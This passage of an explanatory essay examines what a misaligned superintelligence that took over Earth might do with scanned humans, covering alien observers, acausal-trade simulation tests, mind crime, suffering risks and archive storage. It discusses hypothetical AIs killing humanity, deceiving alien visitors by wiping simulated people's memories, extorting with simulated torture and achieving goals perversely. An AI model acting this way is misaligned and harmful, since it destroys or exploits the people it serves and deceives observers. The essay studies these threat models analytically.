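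Distant astronomers might use old light to see what happened on Earth before they met the AI. To distinguish Earth from the Sun at 500 million light years, they would need an array of telescopes about 16,000 kilometres across. At that distance, a mirror 50,000 kilometres wide would catch only about one photon of Earth's reflected light per second. An interstellar civilisation could perhaps build telescopes large enough to detect whether the oxygen in our air had disappeared, which would show that life on Earth had ended, but they couldn't show whether surviving people were content.

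If the AI has already killed everyone, as Consensus-1 does in AI 2027, it might run the stored humans to gain a good reputation with alien visitors. It could start them in a pleasant virtual world, remove their memories of the takeover and present them as a thriving population. Lookalikes without minds would work as well unless the visitors could detect the difference. Alternatively, the AI might delete the scans, because eight billion people's last memories would be strong evidence of what it did to them.

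Aliens also might not care. Australia has opposed Japanese whaling for decades and remains one of Japan's major trading partners. Humans might matter about as much in negotiations between superintelligences as whales do in relations between those countries.

### Warning the neighbours by radio

A 2025 proposal would try to make aliens care before any takeover. People would use existing radio transmitters to warn other civilisations that Earth might soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. They would advise them not to run programs or build machines from instructions sent from Earth until they had confirmed who was in charge here. They would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well.

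The advice is meant to block a fast way for an AI to spread. Instead of travelling to another civilisation, the AI could send a signal containing a harmful program and hope that someone there ran it. If aliens knew to refuse such programs, the AI would gain less from a takeover, so it might be slightly less willing to risk one. The request for reciprocity would give the AI a reason to keep people alive.

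One suggested target for a message is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A reply would take about five million years to arrive, so an AI that had taken over Earth could not rule one out sooner, and it might put off irreversible decisions until then.

A radio message could be readable when it reached Andromeda, although critics object that the galaxy is too far away for a message to have any effect. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could send a beam as bright as a 20-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting in all directions. If a similar radar beamed a message at Andromeda, listeners there with a perfect receiver and a dish roughly 115 kilometres across could read about one bit per second. But the beam would be only about 1,400 light years wide when it arrived, so covering the whole galaxy, which we see at a steep tilt, would take roughly 3,000 to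 4,000 transmissions.

A more serious difficulty is that there is probably no one to receive the message. Hanson and colleagues estimate that only about one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilisation, so Andromeda probably doesn't contain one. A defender of the proposal answers that the real audience is the AI. Someone threatened by an intruder might likewise shout out of the window without knowing whether the police are outside, hoping to worry the intruder. But a superintelligence could estimate the chance of a listener at least as well as the people who sent the message, so the message would influence it only as much as that chance justified.

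The warning could also do harm. If people later built an AI that did serve them, aliens who had received the warning might distrust everything Earth sent. Campaigning to send it could make other work on AI safety look eccentric.

As written, the request for reciprocity would do little for people who had already died and been stored as data, since an AI that had killed its makers could hardly claim to have treated them well. A different message could ask listeners to buy stored humans and give them decent lives. That might attract a few buyers who wanted to rescue them, but any hostile listener would also learn which records were worth holding for ransom.

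## Could agents it never meets give it a reason to run humans?

An AI might also respond to incentives from agents it will never meet or hear from. In acausal trade, two parties with no contact each predict what the other would do, and act on the prediction. Suppose somewhere a civilisation much like ours kept control of its AI, grew rich, and wants to help civilisations that lost control of theirs. It can't send them anything, but it can simulate AIs that believe they have just taken over their worlds, and reward the ones that treat their makers well. An AI that really has taken over can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations, so it might give up a small amount of its resources to treat its makers well.

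Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a LessWrong post, describes such a test in detail:

1. The successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that can take over a world but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself.
2. The AI takes over its simulated world. To pass, it must stop rival AIs, otherwise leave people alone, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
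3. It must make this change before it is smart enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Trying to find out first counts as failing.
4. An AI that passes receives 10 planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

The early change to its code would protect people in the real world. A real AI that expanded across many galaxies would grow confident that nobody was simulating it, but by then the change would have made it unwilling to harm people.

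### From a threat to an offer

Turchin traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised in 2007 that if humanity built a friendly AI, that AI would copy rogue AIs into simulations and switch off any that destroyed humanity there. Because Nelson couldn't know which promise would work best, he also promised on his blog to ask a superhuman AI later which one he should have made, and to keep it if that took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's resources.

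Nelson thought the scheme would probably fail. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a later post on the blog, he points out that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds might not either. He adds that an AI might see the scheme as coercion and ignore it or retaliate.

Turchin's appeal to future AIs doesn't need Nelson's friendly AI. Turchin tells the AI that it can't know how many levels of simulation lie above it, so it should always behave as if someone stronger were watching. He asks for about a millionth of the AI's resources, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of 100,000 stars. He answers the objection that this is just Pascal's wager by saying that the chance of being in a simulation isn't small. He also argues that killing humans is irreversible, while sparing them leaves every option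 open. This second argument is much weaker once the AI has scanned everyone.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he thought humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, for example by simulating AIs that wrongly believe they have won and rewarding the kind ones. Matolcsi develops the same idea in a post. He says it involves no trick, because people in luckier worlds really would be giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones.

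### When kindness pays

Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a test, *R* the reward for passing, and *C* what it loses by sparing humans if its world is real. Sparing them pays if

*qR* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or *q* > *C* / (*R* + *C*).

If sparing humans would gain the AI 10 planets in a test and lose it one planet otherwise, it should spare them when it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, that it is in a test.

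The AI could estimate *q* by comparing the number of tests with the number of real takeovers. If a share *s* of civilisations keep control and each runs *n* tests, there are *sn* simulated AIs for every 1 − *s* real ones that took over. Sparing humans then pays if

*snR* > (1 − *s*)*C*.

Suppose only 1% of civilisations keep control, and each of those runs ten tests with a reward of 10 planets per test, giving away 100 planets in total. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 0.99, so the deal is just worth accepting.

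The AI would probably lose more than one planet, because keeping Earth habitable could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that one in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its resources if aliens are also expanding towards us. A reward of one part in 10 million would bring the threshold back to 1 in 11. He thinks people would give the AI this much. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million.

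### Could the winners afford it?

Soares objected in the comments that payments from other branches of our own history might be far too small. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch, and some branches carry more weight than others. If humanity's failure is already nearly settled, the branches in which it succeeds could have very little weight. Soares calculated that if success would take 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, humans in the successful branches could hardly buy those in the failed branches a single star, even if they spent everything they had.

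Matolcsi replied that the resources could come from any civilisation similar to ours, not only from versions of us who got lucky last year. Soares answered that more distant civilisations would also have many more failed civilisations to save. He had chosen 75 as the point where the resources run out, but he suspected that the true odds for people close to the end were much worse.

Greenblatt suggested more optimistic numbers. If evolved species control 1% of all resources and use a millionth of their share to save others, the losers get one part in 100 million of all resources. The next table compares different assumptions with Greenblatt's estimates that preserving Earth might take a billionth of an AI's resources and scanning everyone a trillionth. In each row, the winners use a millionth of their resources to save others.

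| Weight of the worlds that keep control | Payment per lost world, as a share of its resources | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Preserving Earth |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | Running scans that already exist, but not making them |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹, or a millionth of a star | Running scans that already exist |

Even with today's chips, running everyone alive today at 10²² FLOP/s each would take less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Soares's objection is therefore strong against the hope that distant agents would save Earth through trade, but weak against the idea that they could trade for the running of stored humans. His other objections apply to both.

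He argued that AIs in other worlds might make the AI better offers, and that the successful civilisation might prefer to use its planets for its own people rather than give them to the AI. One commenter added that nobody today can bind their future self, who might treat the promise the way a rich adult treats a childhood vow to spend everything on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their fortune that way. He also thinks it would be enough for a small faction to keep the promise.

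Soares's remaining objection is that humans who have lost control have nothing to offer. Matolcsi thinks our willingness to spend resources on others if we succeed is evidence that others would do the same for us. Soares compares this argument to a child claiming partial credit for a firefighter's rescue because the child would have done the same.

Greenblatt argued that civilisations could insure one another. He imagined three planets that each have an independent 50% chance of losing control, and whose inhabitants all agree to rescue one another if they can. The agreement cuts each planet's chance of dying out from 50% to 12.5%, because a planet then dies out only if all three fail. Soares replied that nobody sells cancer insurance to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, and that competent civilisations could see which ones were doomed. Greenblatt said a sensible person would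 join the pool at the age of ten, before starting to smoke. The insurance comparison depends on whether an advanced civilisation would honour an agreement that it would only have wanted to make before it knew whether it would fail. The pool also helps less if civilisations tend to fail for the same reasons, and gives no protection if they always fail together.

Soares originally argued that the simulators would be guessing among so many imaginable AIs that a real AI could be confident it wasn't one of their guesses. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he agreed that this was wrong. But he still thought the scheme amounted to selling humans to aliens the AI actually meets, since payers nearby could skip the simulations and buy the humans directly.

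### How the AI makes decisions

An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. If it thinks it may be in a test, sparing humans could cause it to receive the reward, so the number of simulations matters to its decision. If it becomes certain that its world is real, it loses this reason to spare them, because nothing it does can affect an agent it will never reach.

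Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the plan that would have been best before it learned which world it was in. An AI that follows it might spare humans even if it knew its world was real, because having this policy earns it rewards in other worlds. Only the total reward matters to it, so a million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each are worth the same as one simulation with a reward of 10 million planets. Whoever gives the reward might not need to simulate anyone if it could predict the AI's choice another way.

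Soares and Greenblatt thought that a capable AI would reason in a way closer to the second, and that the number of simulations was a distraction. Matolcsi agreed about ideal reasoners but wanted to run many simulations anyway, in case the AI that takes over isn't one. Greenblatt warned that an AI swayed by the number of its copies would be easy to exploit, because other simulators could sway it too, and it might end up giving them everything it owned.

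An AI with either theory could still refuse. It might dismiss simulators it has never seen, or see the scheme as a threat and ignore threats as a policy. Nelson's plan to switch off rogue AIs looks much more like a threat than Matolcsi's, which leaves most AIs better off than if nobody had simulated them. The AI that relies on prediction also has a timing problem, because sparing people requires the largest sacrifice during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what the distant agents offering a reward would do.

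In the debate, Greenblatt guessed that this kind of insurance had perhaps a 35% chance of mattering, provided that simple kindness elsewhere hadn't already secured most of the same benefits. His guess was about whether humans would survive, and he gave no figure for whether an AI would run stored humans.

### What the payments would buy

Most versions reward an AI for leaving living people alone. An AI that killed everyone and then ran their scans apparently wouldn't qualify under Nelson's original promise, since it had destroyed humanity. Matolcsi would also reward emulations, but less. He would give an AI 10 planets for leaving humans alone on Earth, minus a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, but only two if it physically killed everyone and ran their uploaded brains in a virtual environment.

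Given these values, an AI might prefer to kill people and run simulations of them. The next table gives its expected gain in planets, compared with killing everyone and running nobody. It assumes that sparing Earth means giving up one planet, that the takeover itself kills no one, and that scanning and running people takes almost no resources.

| Chance of being in a test | Spare the living | Kill them and run their scans |
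|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 | 0.02 |
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 1.00 |

The AI would run the scans if it thought the chance was below 1 in 9, and spare the living if it thought the chance was higher. An agent that wanted to protect living people might therefore refuse to reward emulations, so that the AI could earn a reward only by sparing the living. But an AI that thought the chance was below 1 in 9 would then kill everyone and run no emulations.

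Rewarding the AI for running emulations also makes the test harder to carry out. The simulation has to continue after the AI kills everyone, until it has learned how brains work and started running them. By then, the AI may be clever enough to recognize the simulation. The agent offering the reward could instead reward an early commitment to run the scans later, but would have to check that the AI meant it. Matolcsi would also want assurance that the emulations had experiences like those of physical people.

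Distant agents who are content with emulations may not need the AI at all. One commenter proposed that a successful civilisation could simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to die, and move them out of the simulation into a better life. Soares thought distant rescuers might well do this, because they then wouldn't have to trade with an AI. Anyone with enough computing power can run humans, though only the AI in our world can keep people alive on this Earth. The AI's records would matter only to rescuers who wanted the particular people who died here.

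An alien simulator could instead reward the AI for deleting its records, or for using them in ways no human would choose. Matolcsi expects a young AI to think first of simulators descended from a species like its makers, but he admits there may be too many other candidates for it to guess what any of them want. Scans can be copied, so an AI could run one copy of a person for a rescuer and another for an alien with stranger preferences. It would have to choose between them only if one wanted no copies to run.

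### When the AI runs the tests

A misaligned superintelligence could also run the simulations itself. A commenter asked why an AI that wanted paperclips wouldn't simulate young AIs and reward those that agreed to make them. Matolcsi answered that such deals rarely leave both sides better off. Humans would gladly give up 10 distant planets for one Earth, because they care about Earth far more than an AI does. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't value any one planet this way, so it can't easily offer another AI more than it asks for in return. The two AIs might still gain by making objects that serve both their purposes.

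An AI might have a better reason to simulate its own early days. Matolcsi worries that an AI that cared only about its own survival might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its youth, and let every copy in them live on. A young AI that expected this would have less reason to please human simulators. Another commenter suggested that an AI could run simulations that need little compute, just to outnumber the ones run by humans. But if these simulations offered no reward for harming people, they wouldn't change the choice of an AI that cared only about its total resources in the real universe.

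All of these simulations would have to include people or lookalikes, since a young AI expects to find its makers around it. Matolcsi would prefer to fill his own tests with mindless characters or willing actors from outside the simulation. If that proved impossible, he would give the simulated people a happy afterlife. A misaligned AI could also use lookalikes if they fooled the young AI.

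## What lives would simulated humans have under each motive?

An AI's reason for simulating humans would largely determine what happened to them. The entries in the table are inferred from five possible motives, and a real AI could depart from all of them.

| Motive | Who runs | Copies | Length | Alterations | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A sample of people, or a whole society | Many of a few people | Minutes, or many generations | Memory resets between tests | The AI has its answer or loses interest |
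| Predicting aliens | Typical humans the AI generated | Thousands of histories | Up to a species' whole history | Few, because edits spoil the evidence | The simulated species nears superintelligence |
| Studying its own past | People alive when humans built AIs | One replay, or many variations | Months to decades | Memories cut back to the starting date | The replay reaches the takeover |
| Sale | Whoever the buyer wants | As many as the buyer wants | The buyer decides | None, or as many as the buyer likes | The buyer loses interest |
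| Reward from distant agents | Everyone with a usable scan | Probably one each | As long as the agents require | Few, if the agents check | The required time runs out |

### Why research runs would be short

An AI that simulates humans to learn something has no use for them once it has the answer. Suppose it has 1,000 questions about human behaviour and tests each one on the same 10,000 people for ten simulated minutes, resetting them between tests. That makes ten million individual runs, but only about 190 years of experience. If somebody later ran the same scans for longer, each person would only have lost the memory of some ten-minute stretches. Otherwise, the simulated people would have no experience beyond those tests.

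Questions about how events unfold need longer runs, but the AI can save computing by copying a run partway through. For example, it might simulate one person for 30 years, make 1,000 copies, and try a different event on each copy for a month before stopping it. Together, the copies would live about 83 years, so nearly three quarters of all the experience would come in the last month before a run stops, although every copy would remember 30 years of life. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), a paper about what an observer should expect to experience next, leaves open the possibility that the most common simulations are ones that suddenly shut off.

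The surroundings would probably be sparse too, because an AI that wants to see a person make one decision has a reason to simulate the room they are in and leave out the city around it.

### Realistic hardship

An AI studying history, or using history to predict aliens, needs its simulated people to face what real people faced. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion of gold atom maximisers, the participant who accepted the alien-prediction motive warned that it doesn't guarantee simulated people good or long lives. If anything, the participant thought, it suggests short lives with living standards as poor as those of the past.

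In most societies before modern medicine, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. If about 100 billion people have ever been born, one accurate replay of human history would include tens of billions of child deaths, and a thousand histories of that size would include tens of trillions. A run that covered only the years when people were building AIs would avoid most of these deaths, but it would stop while nearly everyone in it was partway through life.

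Poor conditions don't always make people miserable. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study in which slum residents reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad about her marriage. But the study mainly measured how people judged their lives, not how often they felt bad. The 2012 warning is therefore better supported on the length of simulated lives than on their quality.

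Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI might simulate the past but turn off people's experiences during intense pain. This would be awkward because pain changes how people behave and what they remember. The AI might have to replace the person with a lookalike for a few hours, then write a memory of the pain into the person's simulated mind. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to do this. Turchin and colleagues also point out that if most benevolent AIs refuse to re-create a past full of suffering, indifferent or cruel AIs will run a larger share of the simulations that exist.

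### Mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise his main example, in which an AI simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The AI doesn't need to want to hurt them, because it deletes them simply when it has finished learning from them. The notes also list two more deliberate reasons to create such beings: blackmail, and making minds outside the simulation unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

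Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how an AI could simulate a person without setting out to. If it tries to predict someone as accurately as possible, its model of them may become so detailed that the model is itself a person. The model wouldn't have to be the same person as its subject or have the same experiences.

The number of living or stored humans would not limit the number of models either. An AI that considered 1,000 possible versions of each of 8.2 billion people would create 8.2 trillion models. Arbital invites readers to imagine learning that they are a process inside a superintelligence that is about to shut them down because they no longer produce enough valuable information.

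A clever AI might avoid most of this by accident. Arbital notes that an efficient model could consider a range of possible people at once, much as a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain without predicting the exact weather. But such a model might still contain enough of a person's computation to be conscious. In the comments, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI that wanted to avoid mind crime could learn to recognise it without committing it. Christiano thought a basic understanding of the views of the AI's makers would rule out the worst cases. Yudkowsky thought that learning which computations count as people might require simulating a great many people. A misaligned superintelligence could probably solve this problem, but it might not care which computations count as people.

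People who have written about Bostrom's book disagree about how much mind crime matters. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies calls it less important than the other two disasters on Bostrom's list, which harm people in the outside world, but says it could be as bad as a moral catastrophe in that world. One member of the reading group doubted that it belonged on the list, since it doesn't stop actual humans from living their lives. That objection is weak if a takeover has killed everyone, because the simulated humans would be the only ones left.

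### Suffering on a very large scale

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as one that would cause severe suffering, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Mind crime is one of three ways they think a superintelligence might cause this. Besides Bostrom's psychology experiments, they consider an AI that simulates the evolution of life to estimate whether it is likely to meet other civilisations. Such a simulation could repeat the suffering of wild animals as well as people.

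A thousand faithful re-runs of evolution would easily meet their definition if simulated animals can suffer. A thousand re-runs of human history alone might not, because most creatures that have ever felt pain were non-human animals, and nobody knows how to weigh animal suffering against human suffering.

Their argument depends more on indifference than on cruelty. They cite an essay that describes people as "not evil, just lazy", farming animals cruelly because that is the easiest way to get meat. If growing meat from cells became easier, the same laziness would end the cruelty. By the same reasoning, an indifferent AI would stop running suffering humans as soon as a cruder model gave equally good answers.

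### Would anyone be there to suffer?

All of this assumes that simulated humans are conscious. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) notes that arguments about simulations tend to make this assumption without defending it. The paper considers the assumption reasonable if the program perfectly reproduces the necessary biological processes and lets intelligence arise from them.

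Some philosophers deny that simulated humans would be conscious. An article in Times Higher Education describes materialists who believe that the mind is the brain but argue that computation can't support consciousness because it only manipulates symbols according to rules. The article also argues that Bostrom confuses the idea that a mind doesn't need neurons with the idea that a mind is software. Perhaps some other material could support a mind as neurons do, but only because of its physical properties, in which case running the right program wouldn't be enough. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness also implies that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience, whatever program it ran.

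*Algorithmic idealism* calls the denial that simulated people are conscious a minority view. That denial conflicts with functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Anyone unsure whether simulated people are conscious should still count some of the harm. If the chance is 10%, the expected suffering in a thousand simulated histories equals that in a hundred real ones.

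A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a group of ethicists, questions whether a mind must be conscious for its treatment to matter morally. It describes a computer mind that is aware of itself and has likes and dislikes but no experiences. Putting such a mind in a situation it dislikes still seems bad.

### Buyers who restore and buyers who edit

A rescuer and a collector could buy the same file from the AI and give the person in it very different lives. A rescuer wants things to go well for the person, so it would presumably wake them somewhere comfortable, tell them what had happened, reunite them with people they knew, and let them decide what came next. A collector wants to own or watch humans, and will keep whatever it finds interesting about them and change the rest.

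Emma's story suggests how far such changes could go. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025), the journal version of the paper that introduced her, the company repeatedly rolls her back to earlier, more productive states. It finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. It creates short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem and report back. It induces stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops thinking it. It trains her to hold her new values deeply, so that they feel authentic.

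Bradley and Saad use the story to set out ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while making such a system safe, drawing on widely shared judgements about, for example, deception and wrongful destruction. A collector would have the same tools, though it wouldn't be trying to make anyone safe for humanity. Its edited humans might sincerely say that they were happy, so a visitor could learn very little from their testimony.

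Treating people this way could count as mind crime even though the collector isn't trying to learn anything. Rourke's definition, reported in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics what duties do we owe a sentient digital mind*, covers any abuse or exploitation of digital minds, including digitally mapped human brains.

Even a rescuer might have to alter people. In Emma's fictional case, performance falls sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Real human brains did not evolve to hold ten thousand years of memories, so a person who wanted to live that long might have to choose between forgetting most of it and becoming a different kind of mind.

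In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if people consent to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it if they wouldn't be, including if they object because of what happens to them afterwards. He also counts changes, made without informed consent, that turn someone into an extremely different person. By this test, a rescuer could save people even if it woke them without asking, and a collector's treatment of people could count as killing them even if their simulations kept talking.

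Simulated humans would have the worst lives under a hostile buyer. If the buyer threatened to torture simulated people and its target gave in, it might never need to run them. If the target refused, the buyer might carry out the threat to make later threats credible, and could continue for as long as it had spare computing power.

### Doing what the payer asked

Distant agents who offer the AI rewards would probably want the simulated humans to have good lives, since they would be acting out of concern for those humans. The AI would run the simulations only for the reward, so it would have a reason to meet the conditions using as few resources as possible. Bostrom calls a related problem perverse instantiation, where an AI achieves a goal in a way its makers did not intend. The IEET summary gives the example of an AI that is supposed to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes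 in the pleasure centres of their brains.

An agent that asked only for a billion happy years might get eight billion people in a permanent stupor. It would do better to require that people keep their memories, have company and can change their circumstances. A civilisation with its own superintelligence could probably write good conditions, but someone there would have to care enough to include them.

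### Could any of these lives be good?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most of these lives would not be good. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, "the outcome would likely be horrible." They say the same of an AI that valued us as historical relics. They argue that people need many things at once to flourish, and that an AI that valued one feature of humans would be unlikely to value all the rest in the right way.

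Yudkowsky has applied similar reasoning to imagined aliens who share almost all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience with tiny variations. A well-meaning rescuer could make a similar mistake.

This argument is strong for AIs and collectors that choose what to do with humans according to their own tastes, but weaker for a rescuer that lets people choose for themselves, because such a rescuer doesn't need to know what makes a human life go well.

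Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument by Carl Shulman. Some civilisations may build computers that produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others may do the same for suffering. If pleasure and suffering take similar amounts of energy, even a slight tendency towards benevolence would lead to more happiness than suffering overall. The argument needs many independent decision-makers, so it applies less well to a single uncaring superintelligence, which could prevent anyone from creating the happiness. The possibility of extortion also weakens the argument, because it gives even agents with no taste for cruelty a reason to create suffering.

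Long runs would matter far more than their number suggests:

| Run | Years of human experience |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, each put to 10,000 people for ten minutes | 190 |
| 1,000 human histories, each with 100 billion people living 50 years | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| One rescuer running 8.2 billion people for a million years | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |

One patient rescuer could create more years of human life than a thousand simulated histories. If simulating a person takes 10²² FLOP/s, today's chips could run the whole rescue in about a month using the Sun's full output. A torturer with the same computing power could simulate people for just as long.

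## Would the records simply stay in storage?

An AI that had scanned humanity could leave the scans in storage without ever choosing to, because they would stay there unless it decided to run or delete them. Running people takes a long series of steps, which the AI would have to prefer to other uses of the same computers. Deleting the scans is a much smaller decision, but the AI would still have to make it.

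### How big the archive would be

At a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) per person, records of 8.2 billion people would take up 8.2 × 10²⁴ bytes. Existing technology could hardly store that much. According to *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, manufacturers shipped 59.2 exabytes (5.92 × 10¹⁹ bytes) of LTO tape, a common archive medium, in 2021, for $0.51 billion. At that rate and price, making enough tape for everyone would take about 139,000 years and cost $71 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output. The tape would last only about ten years.

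Microsoft researchers have developed a denser medium that needs far less upkeep. They use extremely short laser pulses to write data inside glass plates 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, each holding 4.84 terabytes. The archive would take about 1.7 trillion plates, which would weigh roughly 107 million tonnes and, packed together, form a cube 365 metres on a side. At the 10.1 nanojoules per bit they achieved, writing all the plates would use as much energy as the world's power stations produce in about two days, not counting the rest of the equipment. Speed is a bigger problem. One laser beam writes 25.6 million bits per second, so a billion beams would need 81 years. The blogger expects the technology to fail commercially because the market is too small to bring down the price of the lasers, but an AI with its own factories wouldn't need a market.

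Records stored in glass need no power. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), a set of slides by the project's research director, points out that nobody has to keep copying or checking the data, so the cost of an archive depends on how much its owner uses it. The researchers heated samples to between 440 and 500 °C and extrapolated that the data would survive more than 10,000 years at 290 °C, and longer at room temperature. Their estimate doesn't cover breakage or corrosion, and the kind of glass they tested holds only about 2 terabytes per plate. But even if the AI rewrote everything every 10,000 years for a billion years, the writing would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a sixth of a millisecond.

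A young AI could also store the brains themselves and scan them later. At 1.4 kilograms each, 8.2 billion brains weigh about 11.5 million tonnes, roughly a tenth as much as the glass. The AI would have to fix or freeze them soon after death, and it couldn't back up a brain it hadn't scanned.

### Why keep what it never expects to run?

An AI that keeps the records can decide later, when it knows more, whether to run them. This may be reason enough to keep records it will probably never run.

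Let *W* be what running humans would turn out to be worth to the AI at some later date, minus the value of the best other use of the computing. If the AI keeps the records, it can wait until it knows *W* and run people only if *W* is positive. If it has to choose now between running people and deleting them, it can only go by the average. The gain from being able to wait, which economists call option value, is

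E[max(*W*, 0)] − max(E[*W*], 0),

where E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that *W* will be 1,000,000 units, and otherwise it will be −10. The average is about −9, so the AI wouldn't run anyone today. But keeping the records is worth 10⁻⁶ × 1,000,000 = 1 unit, so the AI should keep them if storage uses less than that. In 999,999 futures out of a million, it then keeps the records for as long as it chooses and never runs anyone.

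People also store data that they may never read. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts keeps a second copy of its most critical data on separate tapes, some of them off site, and only needs to read these tapes if something goes wrong, according to its *Data Handling System*. One participant in an online discussion of AI takeover thought that a very powerful AI would lose little by killing everyone if it kept a few yottabytes (10²⁴ bytes each) of genomes and connectomes in cold storage, because it could recreate humans from them if it ever needed to.

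A stored record doesn't expire, so an AI that expects emulation to take less computing next century has a reason to postpone a run, and it may have the same reason a century later. That reason disappears only when its hardware gets close to the physical limits.

Option value is a weaker argument for keeping everyone's records, since a sample would answer nearly any general question about humans. The records of a million people would fit on about 13,000 tonnes of glass. If storage were scarce just after the takeover, an AI with no plans to sell particular people might keep a sample of that size and never record the rest.

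### Reading without running

The scans alone would answer most questions an AI might have about the people in its archive, and it could read each one quickly. At a petabyte, one person's scan would fill about 207 glass plates. *Project Silica* (Anderson, Aranas and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the storage system's design, simulates plate readers that run at up to 210 megabytes per second. With one reader per plate, the AI could load the whole scan in under seven hours.

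The AI could also keep the results, which take up much less space than the scans. Once it had a good statistical model of human brains, it would use that model and leave the scans in storage.

An AI that wanted to be able to run people later might emulate a few early on to test its scans, while it could still improve its scanning method. Engineers are often advised to check a backup in a similar way, by restoring something from it, since an untested copy may turn out to be useless. The AI could do much of this testing with animals, though, and an AI that thinks it will probably never use the records has little reason to check that they work.

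### How often people reopen their own archives

Human archives offer some evidence about what happens to data that owners keep just in case. *Analysis of the ECMWF Storage Landscape* (Grawinkel, Nagel and colleagues, 2015) examines two systems at the weather centre, an archive of about 14.8 petabytes of files that users had chosen to store and a 37.9-petabyte database of weather observations and forecasts. By September 2014, people or programs had ever read only 26.3% of the files on tape in the user archive and 23% of those in the database.

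*Understanding Long-Term Storage Access Patterns* (Adams, 2013) analysed three years of logs from the archive of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). The archive held about 69 million files at the end of that period, and at least 18 million never appeared in the logs. Of the files that did appear, about 70% had a single user action in three years, usually their own creation. *Archival Storage at NCAR* (Miller, 2012) found that the ratio of reads to writes had fallen by a factor of four since a similar study in 1993. *Evolutionary Trends in a Supercomputing Tertiary Storage Environment* (Frank, Miller and colleagues, 2012) suggested that archivists might consider what data is worth before storing it, because people are less and less likely to retrieve it.

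Commercial archives also seem to be read rarely. Anderson and colleagues examined six months of activity in Microsoft's cloud archive in 2022 and found that customers wrote 47 megabytes for every megabyte they read. When Facebook designed its archive in 2013, its engineers expected subpoenas to be the main reason for reading anything.

Large stores that people use every day, by contrast, can deliver more data than they take in. Purandare, Bittman and Miller (2022), in *Analysis and Workload Characterization of the CERN EOS Storage System*, counted more than 300 petabytes of reads against 150 petabytes of writes in 11 months at the particle physics laboratory. The ECMWF database also delivered 91.6 petabytes over about four years while taking in 35.9. Only 8 of the petabytes delivered came from tape, and the rest came from faster storage that held recent or popular data, so tapes can be little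 used even in a busy store.

An AI would probably read its records of humans more than people read most human archives, because reading would take it little effort. People who use archives are busy, and many forget what they stored, but programs don't have this problem. Adams, Storer and Miller (2012), in *Analysis of Workload Behavior in Scientific and Historical Long-Term Data Repositories*, found that search engines and internal maintenance could routinely go through large parts of public archives and account for most of the accesses. An AI could index every brain scan in the same way.

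Maintaining the records also requires reading them. NCAR moved its whole archive to new equipment during the three years, so its computers read every file that survived. Adams writes that the engineers' old rule of "Write-Once, Read-Maybe" then becomes "Read-Eventually". An AI that rewrote its glass every 10,000 years would read every person's record 100,000 times in a billion years. It would copy the data without running any of it, much as NCAR's computers copied old climate simulations without rerunning them.

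Running a mind takes much more computing than reading a file, so the share of records that an AI runs should be well below the quarter or so that ECMWF's users and programs read. The evidence suggests that an AI would never run most of the stored humans, but it doesn't suggest that the AI would run none, because people read something in every one of these archives.

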